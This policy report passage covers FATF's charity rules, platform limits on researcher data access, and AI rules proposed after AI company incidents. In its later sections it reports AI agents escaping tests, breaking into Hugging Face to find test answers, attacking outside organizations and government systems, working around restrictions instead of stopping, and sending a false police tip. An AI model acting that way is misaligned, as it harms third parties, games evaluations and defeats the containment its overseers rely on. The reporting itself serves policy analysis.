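Some people interviewed by van Broekhoven and colleagues wanted to abolish Recommendation 8 and treat nonprofits like any other legal entity. A nonprofit representative from the Western Balkans and Turkey objected that "removing it will disarm us", since nonprofits can cite the revised text against their governments. Abolishing it would also leave in place FATF's other rules, which authoritarian governments have used to freeze the accounts of journalists and opposition politicians.

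Recent country ratings are mixed. FATF's regional body for eastern and southern Africa reviewed Mozambique on ten recommendations and raised its rating on all except Recommendation 8, where it remained non-compliant, according to AMLP Forum, a news service on financial crime. Burkina Faso improved its rating on Recommendation 8. The Brussels Times' *Azerbaijan, Croatia, Estonia confront flaws in fighting illicit finance* reports that Azerbaijan gained better ratings on seven recommendations after changes that included its rules on nonprofits. These ratings measure how well a country's laws match the standard, so a government can improve its rating without any bank reopening an account.

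FATF's newest full evaluations put more weight on results. In February 2026 it adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF 2026), and in June on Canada and Türkiye. Evaluators who look at results are more likely to notice that a government has closed harmless charities, if they treat this as a failure. Five countries are too few to show whether the 2023 revision is working.

### How researchers lost access to Facebook's data

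The platforms themselves imposed the restrictions on social media research. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had set up a company separate from his academic work and built a personality test for Facebook users. About 270,000 people used it. Until 2015, Facebook let such apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and the press exposed this on March 17, 2018.

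Facebook said Kogan had lied and broken its rules by sharing the data, although it accepted that he had collected it through its normal channels. Kogan replied that he had built the app as a developer, not as a Cambridge scholar. In *After the ‘APIcalypse’*, a critical history of the episode, Bruns argues that blaming Kogan drew attention away from Facebook's own business of using personal data to target advertising.

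Researchers and companies collected data through *application programming interfaces* (APIs), which let a program request information from a platform automatically. On April 4, 2018, without warning researchers, Facebook sharply reduced the data available through its APIs about public events, groups and pages, and closed the public API of its subsidiary Instagram almost four months ahead of schedule.

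Facebook's changes disabled or badly damaged at least five research tools, according to Bastos and Walker. One was Netvizz, which organized public Facebook data into spreadsheets and had more than 300 academic citations, according to The Next Web's *Facebook’s attitude towards researchers should worry you* (2018). Researchers had used it to study Norwegian parties' videos and public opinion about the London Olympics. Netvizz did not collect personal data on users, but it failed Facebook's new review, and its developer, Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam, stepped back from the project.

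Twitter tightened developer registration that July. It also refused to renew its contract with Texifter, which sold historical tweets to academics, and Texifter closed the service in September.

Nobody seems to have counted the studies that ended because of these changes. Netvizz's citations measure how useful the tool had been, not how much research was lost. In an April 2018 open letter in Internet Policy Review, *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, leading researchers said that thousands of social scientists had been using such data, but they did not say how many projects were canceled.

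A better count of disrupted studies exists for Twitter, now called X, which ended free academic access to its data in 2023 after Elon Musk bought it. Researchers canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies, according to a survey and interviews reported by The Japan Times (2023). Cambridge Analytica did not cause that closure, so the figure can only suggest how much research may depend on one platform's data.

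### Privacy or pretext

Facebook had good reason to restrict access to personal data. *Where Have All the Data Gone?* (2021) describes the APIs as perhaps the most generous and least scrutinized sources of digital data, open to anyone with a few programming skills. Rieder had warned in 2013 that apps could take too much data. A user who agrees to a personality test cannot consent for her friends, and Kogan's case had shown that a university post does not guarantee good conduct. In CJR's *Social media giants are restricting research vital to journalism* (2019), researchers at Syracuse University accepted that a few unethical people had "rightly" put the platforms on the defensive.

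But Facebook had ended apps' access to friends' data in 2015, so the 2018 restrictions mostly cut off access to other data. The privacy case is reasonable for posts in a group, whose members may not expect strangers to collect them, but much weaker for a politician's public page. The open letter proposed a separate API for researchers whose work an ethics board supervised. This would have kept out most commercial users without stopping the research.

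Critics suspected that the platforms were using the scandal to avoid scrutiny. Facebook had introduced some of its limits in February 2018, before the scandal broke, and had already planned to close Instagram's API. Perriam, Birkbak and Freeman (2019) point out that it also kept access open for marketers and advertisers. Overcompliance would have had the same result, so this does not prove bad faith. Advertisers bring in money that can outweigh a legal risk, while academics bring in almost none and sometimes publish embarrassing findings.

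Facebook's later conduct is stronger evidence for the critics. In early 2019 it changed its website's code, which disabled a tool from the news organization ProPublica that volunteers used to record the political advertisements they saw. The tool did not use an API. In August 2021 Facebook cut off a New York University project that studied its advertising, and suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission had required this. Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the commission, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not forbid exceptions for good-faith research and that he hoped Facebook was not using privacy as a "pretext". Facebook had by then acknowledged that its explanation was wrong.

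Facebook's $5 billion settlement also cannot explain the closures of April 2018, because it came the following year. Ingram (2021), in *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, nevertheless attributes severe limits on Facebook's API partly to the settlement's later effects. A penalty that large would certainly have made any company more cautious. Privacy and self-interest probably both influenced the first closures, but the false explanation in 2021 is hard to attribute to caution alone.

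The platforms offered substitutes that they controlled. Facebook supported Social Science One, a program in which academics chose which projects would receive Facebook data. The program's first call for proposals barred research into Facebook's internal policies and decisions, and its chairs could reject a project that had passed both scientific and ethical review. An earlier Twitter scheme had funded only six of 1,300 applications. Scientific American's *How Facebook Hinders Misinformation Research* describes another Facebook program, which Princeton researchers abandoned because the company could review their work before publication. Companies could also end voluntary access whenever they chose. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Facebook's parent, Meta, closed its widely used research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

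### A legal right to data in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a claim to data that a company cannot simply withdraw. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. About 25 services qualify (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*), including ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a search engine in August 2026. However, a right to a service's data is not the same as access to test an AI model.

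Article 40 has two parts. Since 2023 it has required platforms to give researchers access to publicly available data. It also lets *vetted researchers* request internal data, such as figures on how a platform recommends posts, to study "systemic risks" to the EU. These include harm to elections, children and fundamental rights. The rules for internal data took effect on October 29, 2025, and a request goes through several steps:

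1. The researcher applies through an EU website and asks only for data that the study needs. She must disclose her funding and commit to publishing the results, as the Croatian regulator explains in HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*.
2. The application goes to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. She can apply in her own country or in the one where the platform is established, but the coordinator in the platform's country decides, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency.
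3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
4. The platform gives the researcher access under conditions that protect personal data and business secrets.

This arrangement addresses much of the privacy objection because a public authority checks both the researcher and the need for the data. It also takes the first decision away from the company that the research might embarrass.

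*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20, 2026, but none had yet obtained data. On May 19, Commission officials and national coordinators had met the platforms to prepare the first requests. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published lessons from their rejected application to help others avoid the same result.

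It is hard for outsiders to ask for internal data when they do not know what a company has. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that researchers must show that their requests are necessary and proportionate, but may not know enough to say exactly which data they need. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that funding is a further obstacle, because funders often want proof of access before they pay for a study, while researchers need funding to get through a long application. Large universities can cope with this more easily than small groups.

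The older right to public data has problems too. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unclear vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. The platforms run this application process themselves, so a company that dislikes a project has more opportunity to obstruct it. Britain, which is outside the EU, was still discussing how to improve access in September 2026, when an expert taskforce found significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

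### How long the repairs took

The times in the table run from FATF's 2001 standard for charities and from Facebook's April 2018 closures for researchers.

| Repair | Time taken | What it needed | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing "particularly vulnerable", 2016 | 15 years | A global coalition and FATF's agreement | National laws and bank systems based on the old text |
| Requiring proportionate measures, 2023 | 22 years | More lobbying and FATF's own review of the harm | Deliberate misuse, and accounts that lose money for banks |
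| EU right to public platform data, 2023 | About 5 years | A new EU law | Delays and refusals by platforms |
| EU procedure for internal data, 2025 | 7½ years | More detailed rules and national regulators to apply them | No researcher had obtained data by May 2026 |

Researchers got their remedy sooner partly because the EU was already writing a large law on online platforms. Congress had similarly used the 1969 tax bill to take up proposals pending since 1965. Charities had to persuade an international body whose members could then interpret the new wording differently. But a charity can try another bank, while researchers can get most of Facebook's data only from Facebook.

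The two remedies also affect companies' incentives differently. The European Commission can fine a platform that breaks the Digital Services Act, so refusing a researcher can now cost the platform money. Recommendation 8 contains no penalty for a bank that turns away a safe charity. Unless a government adds one, a small charity's best chance of being accepted is to make itself cheaper for the bank to check.

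## Rules adopted or proposed after misconduct by AI companies

The main laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union predate the summer of 2026, when the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computers. Those laws mostly bind companies that train very large models. The proposals that followed particular companies' conduct are less clear about whom they cover. One, a response to OpenAI, could have covered a university that helped a professor start a business.

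### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Critics, including former employees, argued that control over the technology was a charitable asset and that the nonprofit was giving it up for investors' benefit. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control.

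The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. Both attorneys general let the deal go ahead on conditions, including these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits.
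- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Neither official concluded that OpenAI had broken the law, so it is debatable whether the episode counts as misconduct. People who thought OpenAI had betrayed a charitable promise still proposed new rules in response.

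The conditions apply to no other organization. California's Department of Justice already reviews major steps by charities, such as closing, merging or transferring nearly all their assets, and it may ask for an independent appraisal, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. It could therefore study one organization's plans and negotiate over them. A legislature has less freedom to single out one organization, as the dispute over ACORN's funding showed, so lawmakers who want to stop one company tend to write rules for a class of organizations that includes it.

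### Two attempts to describe OpenAI without naming it

Diane Papan, a Democrat in California's Assembly, introduced a bill, AB 501, in March 2025. It did not mention OpenAI, but according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), it would have applied to "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five years. It would have barred these nonprofits from becoming businesses or public benefit corporations, and from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total.

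A nonprofit would have met the bill's revenue test by averaging $20 million a year, far less than OpenAI's revenue. But the bill would not have affected most nonprofits that met the test, since few charities want to become companies. The blameless organization most likely to be restricted was a research group that had outgrown its donors and wanted investors, as Apollo Research did in 2026, if it was large enough for the bill to cover.

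Papan removed all of this ten days after filing the bill. The new version dealt only with liens on aircraft, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). GovBuddy's *AB 501* (2026) lists the bill as signed into law on September 27, 2026, but the final law concerns lawsuits and liens, not AI.

Californians can also propose laws and put them to a vote if they collect enough signatures. In December 2025 Poornima Ramarao, whose late son had worked at OpenAI, filed such a proposal with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (Ballotpedia, 2025). The first version would have created a state board with power to reverse conversions made since January 1, 2024. That version applied to research nonprofits with assets of more than $1 billion whose founding documents promised to benefit humanity or the public. These criteria could have covered a wealthy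 medical research institute that had never considered converting.

Ramarao amended the proposal a month later. Ramarao (2026), in *California Charitable Assets Protection Act*, defined a "charitable research organization" as a nonprofit that met three conditions:

- It had been a 501(c)(3) organization.
- It had registered with California's attorney general or held charitable assets in the state.
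- It had engaged in research, development, technology creation "or similar activities", or its assets came from such work.

This definition had no minimum size and did not mention AI. The amended measure mainly covered such organizations after a "conversion", along with the companies that received their assets. It would not have restricted the medical institute as long as the institute stayed an ordinary charity.

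The problem was the definition of "conversion", which included transferring "substantial assets" to a for-profit company. It also included setting up a structure in which the nonprofit kept "control rights" over a company, and those rights could be as slight as permission to attend board meetings. If a private university in California transferred valuable patents to a professor's start-up and asked for an observer's seat on its board, the university would arguably have gone through a conversion, even though it still taught students and made no profit. An AI safety nonprofit that spun off a software company would have faced the same question. The definitions of "conversion" and "control rights" also referred to each other, so a court might have had to decide what each one covered.

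The board would have defined each covered organization's continuing charitable obligations, according to the official summary in the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026). The California Secretary of State explains that an organization developing advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding its technology's capabilities. The board would also have had wide discretion over organizations that had promised to benefit humanity or the public, because for them the text defined "safety and security" to include environmental sustainability, protection from economic displacement and eight other subjects.

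AI safety groups would also have gained some influence. Three of the nine people vetting candidates for the board would have come from organizations working on subjects such as AI safety and existential risk, so a group could have helped choose its own regulator.

Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* listed the oversight initiative in March 2026 as one that might reach the November ballot. There is no sign that it became law. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* reports that a separate proposal to license AI companies' capabilities did not reach the ballot.

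### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that an unreleased model had escaped from an internal test and searched for the test's answers. Anthropic said that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

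Another OpenAI agent had entered four Australian government systems in June, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until mid-September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had apparently not obtained anyone's personal details. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

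On October 9, Anthropic (2026) described further cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This also stopped tests that had caused no trouble, and tests on a simulated internet may miss things that a model would do on the real one. But Anthropic imposed the suspension on its own work and can lift it at any time.

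The companies' main faults were weak containment and, in Australia, a late warning. None of the incidents required a dishonest executive, so they are closer to the laboratory accidents of 2014 than to the fraud at FTX. Two leading developers had similar failures within months, so others running equally capable agents could plausibly have them too. A rule for all such developers would therefore not necessarily be unfair to those that have had no incident.

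### Europe and the research exemption

The EU could respond under an existing law, the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's AI Office gained power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, the date set in the Act. This was shortly after news of the Hugging Face break-in, and the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the Commission considers them covered by the Act's definitions of AI systems and models.

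OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU AI Office. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that the Commission's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

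The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

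The companies' best defense is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues that this exemption probably covers the Hugging Face case, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of models already on the market. He considers this a serious gap, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

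People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) gives this argument some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the Commission can rely on Article 55 only if Article 2(8) does not exclude the activity from the Act.

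The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI did not intend its agent to attack Hugging Face, so the attack may fall outside this definition even though the agent was loose on the internet. The wording therefore allows an odd result, in which a company could lose the exemption by carefully planning a real-world test but keep it by letting an agent escape.

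Apollo Research offers a different way around the exemption, arguing that the Act may start to apply when a company deploys a system internally, before any customer can use it. This would matter for an agent that writes the company's code or does other real work, but less for a model that was only being tested. Apollo sells evaluations to developers and might gain from broader testing requirements, but its argument rests on the Act's text, which treats putting a system into service separately from selling it.

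Much therefore depends on which model misbehaved and what it was doing. Article 2(8) covers only activity before release, so it offers little protection for tests of a model already on sale. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released the year before, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. Küsters is probably right about unreleased models and the duty to report incidents, but the Commission has a much better case when the model had already been released.

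A narrower exemption would do little direct harm to outside evaluators. The duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, the organizations that develop a model and put it on the market, and a group that only tests someone else's model is not a provider. Universities have more reason to worry, because their researchers often publish models and code. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face could be liable, despite the Act's stated commitment not to interfere with science. A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), protects models developed solely for scientific research, but anyone may use a published model for other purposes.

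### Australia's plans

Albanese's government was already moving toward stricter AI laws when it learned of the Medicare breach. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) describes the breach as accelerating that push. On November 10, 2026 Albanese announced a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies:

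- Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment.
- Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
- Notify the government quickly of incidents.
- Allow independent evaluation of their models.
- Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
- Respond to new standards as the technology changes.

These duties would apply to "frontier AI companies", which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The announced definition has no threshold for computing power or revenue, but the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and could add one before then.

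The plan could help independent testing, though not necessarily nonprofits. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government's own AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes the magazine and represents technology workers, wants "clear capability requirements" for people who test high-risk models. If the government turned that suggestion into a licensing requirement, a small evaluator could face a new restriction because of OpenAI's breach.

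Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of an inquiry by the prime minister's department (PM&C). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concluded that OpenAI's first disclosure was made too late and by an inadequate method. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behavior and incidents involving agents. It also suggested protections for developers "and others" who report incidents or near misses, modeled on existing limits on how the government may use information about cyberattacks. These protections could work as a safe harbor for a nonprofit that reports its own mistake.

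Another, broader recommendation is that officials consider a criminal offense for a company that develops a model that causes harm, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. As described so far, the offense would apply to developers of any size, not only frontier developers. Many Australian charities are legally companies, so a nonprofit that modified a model for an experiment might be covered. The "reasonable steps" condition would protect a careful group only if it could predict what a court would consider reasonable. The government has agreed only that officials should study the idea and has not published draft text.

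### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 came more from worry about future disasters than from any one company's misconduct. It grew out of SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before convening a group of experts to propose a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

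Advocacy groups concerned with AI safety helped write the rule. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. The sponsors had good reason to keep small research groups out of the bill's definitions.

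SB 53 covers any *frontier developer*, a person or organization that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties and fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, those that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law therefore covers some work that the EU's exemption may leave out.

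However, it would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly breaks into a website to find test answers may meet neither condition.

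New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test. The change matters for nonprofits because one could spend $100 million of a donor's money on computing while earning almost nothing.

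Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, well before the escapes. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them to a federal testing program. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model, while California's SB 53 counts only the computing power that a developer itself has used. A university that retrained a very large open model to study its dangers could therefore fall under the Senate bill but not SB 53.

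### Which organizations the rules cover

The computing thresholds are easier to compare in dollars. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, and rents for $2 an hour.

cost = operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2

| Operations used in training | Where the threshold applies | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | $140 million |
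| 10²⁵ | EU, models presumed to carry *systemic risk* | $14 million |
| 10²³ | EU, guideline for calling a model general-purpose | $140,000 |

No ordinary evaluator or university comes near the American threshold. A well-funded research consortium could reach the EU's higher threshold, and a single university department could reach its lower one. The lower threshold brings much lighter duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy, and open-source models are exempt from some of them. The cost of reaching a threshold falls as chips improve, so the thresholds will gradually cover smaller organizations unless lawmakers raise them. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

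The next table shows how each rule or proposal would treat two kinds of bystander: a nonprofit that only tests other organizations' models and a university that trains its own.

| Rule or proposal | Size threshold | Research exemption | Nonprofit evaluator | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | No general one, but giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation is not "deploying" it | Outside | Outside at current scale |
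| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | The text passed in 2025 excluded accredited universities doing academic research | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | Work before release, and models solely for scientific research | Outside | Outside unless it releases a very large model |
| EU AI Act, other general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations; no revenue test | The same | Outside unless it releases a model | Possibly inside if it releases a model |
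| Australia's six duties | None announced; "most technologically advanced" models | None announced | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Australia's possible criminal offense | None announced | None announced | Possibly inside if it modifies models | Unclear |
| California charities initiative, as amended | None for a research charity that converts | None in its definitions | Inside only after a "conversion" | Possibly inside after creating a start-up |

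In Europe, an evaluator can become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying one as well as by building one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Safety researchers who briefly retrain a model to see whether it can be made dangerous use far less than that.

The rules also differ in how closely they are connected to misconduct.

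| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Connection with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | In force since October 2025 | Direct, and limited to OpenAI |
| AB 501 as first drafted | Abandoned in April 2025 | Direct |
| California charities initiative | No sign of adoption | Direct |
| SB 53 | In force | Little: it followed a vetoed bill |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Little: it predates the agents' escapes |
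| EU AI Act | In force, with two investigations planned | Already under way; the escapes supplied the first major cases |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in 2025 | Predates the escapes |
| Australia's six duties | Legislation planned for 2027 | Already under way; the Medicare breach sped them up |
| Australia's possible criminal offense | Under study | Direct |
| Anthropic's suspension of live internet access | Announced in October 2026 | Direct, and self-imposed |

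The drafters of the enacted laws had time to add numerical thresholds and were thinking about powerful models in general. The drafters of AB 501 and the charities initiative had one company in mind, OpenAI, and had to guess which of its features to use in the definition. They chose legal form, revenue and past transactions, which many harmless organizations share with OpenAI. There are too few cases to prove that rules written in response to a scandal are worse, but there was a similar contrast in 1969 between the proposals the Treasury had prepared and the restrictions Congress improvised after the hearings.

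The numerical thresholds are also flawed because they depend on who trained a model, while the escapes happened when someone ran one. A nonprofit that gives a capable agent a task and internet access creates much the same danger as a company that does so, even if the nonprofit has never trained a model. Current laws don't cover such a nonprofit. If the next escape happens at an outside evaluator, lawmakers will have a good reason to regulate testing itself, and they would intend such a rule to cover AI safety nonprofits.

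## How likely such rules are to hamper AI safety nonprofits

No legislature or agency appears to have restricted AI safety nonprofits because of something an AI company did. Most of the pressure on these groups in 2025 and 2026 came from AI companies or from politicians with other aims. A future rule could still hurt them by limiting what they may test, cutting off their access to models, threatening their tax status, scaring away donors and banks, or requiring them to disclose more.

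### Limits on testing

Evaluators often need versions of a model that the public cannot use. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. After a model escapes or is stolen, a government might forbid developers to give such versions to outsiders. This would be a sensible precaution against leaks, but evaluators who can test a model only with its safeguards on cannot tell what it could do without them.

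No government appears to have proposed such a ban. The laws already passed mostly apply to organizations that train very large models. Vaguer ideas pose a greater risk to evaluators, such as the suggestion in Australia that people who test high-risk models should meet set requirements. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access for its evaluations was voluntary.

Such rules are more likely to hamper groups that test without a developer's consent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants authorized testing of how agents deal with access controls and other security measures. A company can reasonably want to know who is attacking its systems. But if a legislature required authorization by law, a developer could keep out a critic by withholding it.

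### Access to models

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and free to download. If American developers stopped cooperating, METR could still test the models they sell to the public, but not unreleased ones like the model that broke into Hugging Face.

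OpenAI asked METR to audit that break-in independently. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff. One was Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the audit, and another was Mikita Balesni, who had worked with him on OpenAI's own investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information.

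Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang, the third, says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email, which the company had earlier let her do for recruiting. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

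BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had found "a significant breach of trust" and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the details, and Korbak's account rests on a private conversation, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The effect on evaluators may be similar either way, because an employee who sees METR's contact escorted out of the building will probably be more careful about what to tell METR.

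The researchers' worst fear did not come true. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organizations would work within the company. Two of the four, METR and Transluce, are nonprofits. The others are Apollo Research and Goodfire. METR is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce and Apollo have described their terms in more detail.

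| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months |
| Subject | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| What OpenAI can remove from the published report | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
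| Other limits on publication | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the assessor can say about these limits | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions |

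In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

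OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to more employees. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right that it falls short, though the terms still look better than those of June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's entire published account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

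The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found a similar danger, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report. OpenAI has good reasons to protect unreleased products, and no law requires it to give outsiders access.

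### Tax status

On August 27, 2026, the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning nonprofits and wanted to finish much of the work before the November elections. The groups it named included the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. In a September 2 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators asked the Treasury and the IRS for the plan and its criteria. They pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials from asking the IRS, even indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

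The senators were relying on a newspaper report, and the head of the IRS had told the committee earlier in the year that the president's criticism of his opponents did not influence the agency. But House Democrats complained in a letter, released by Rep. Doggett's office (2026), that the agency had not answered any of the 16 questions they sent it in the spring.

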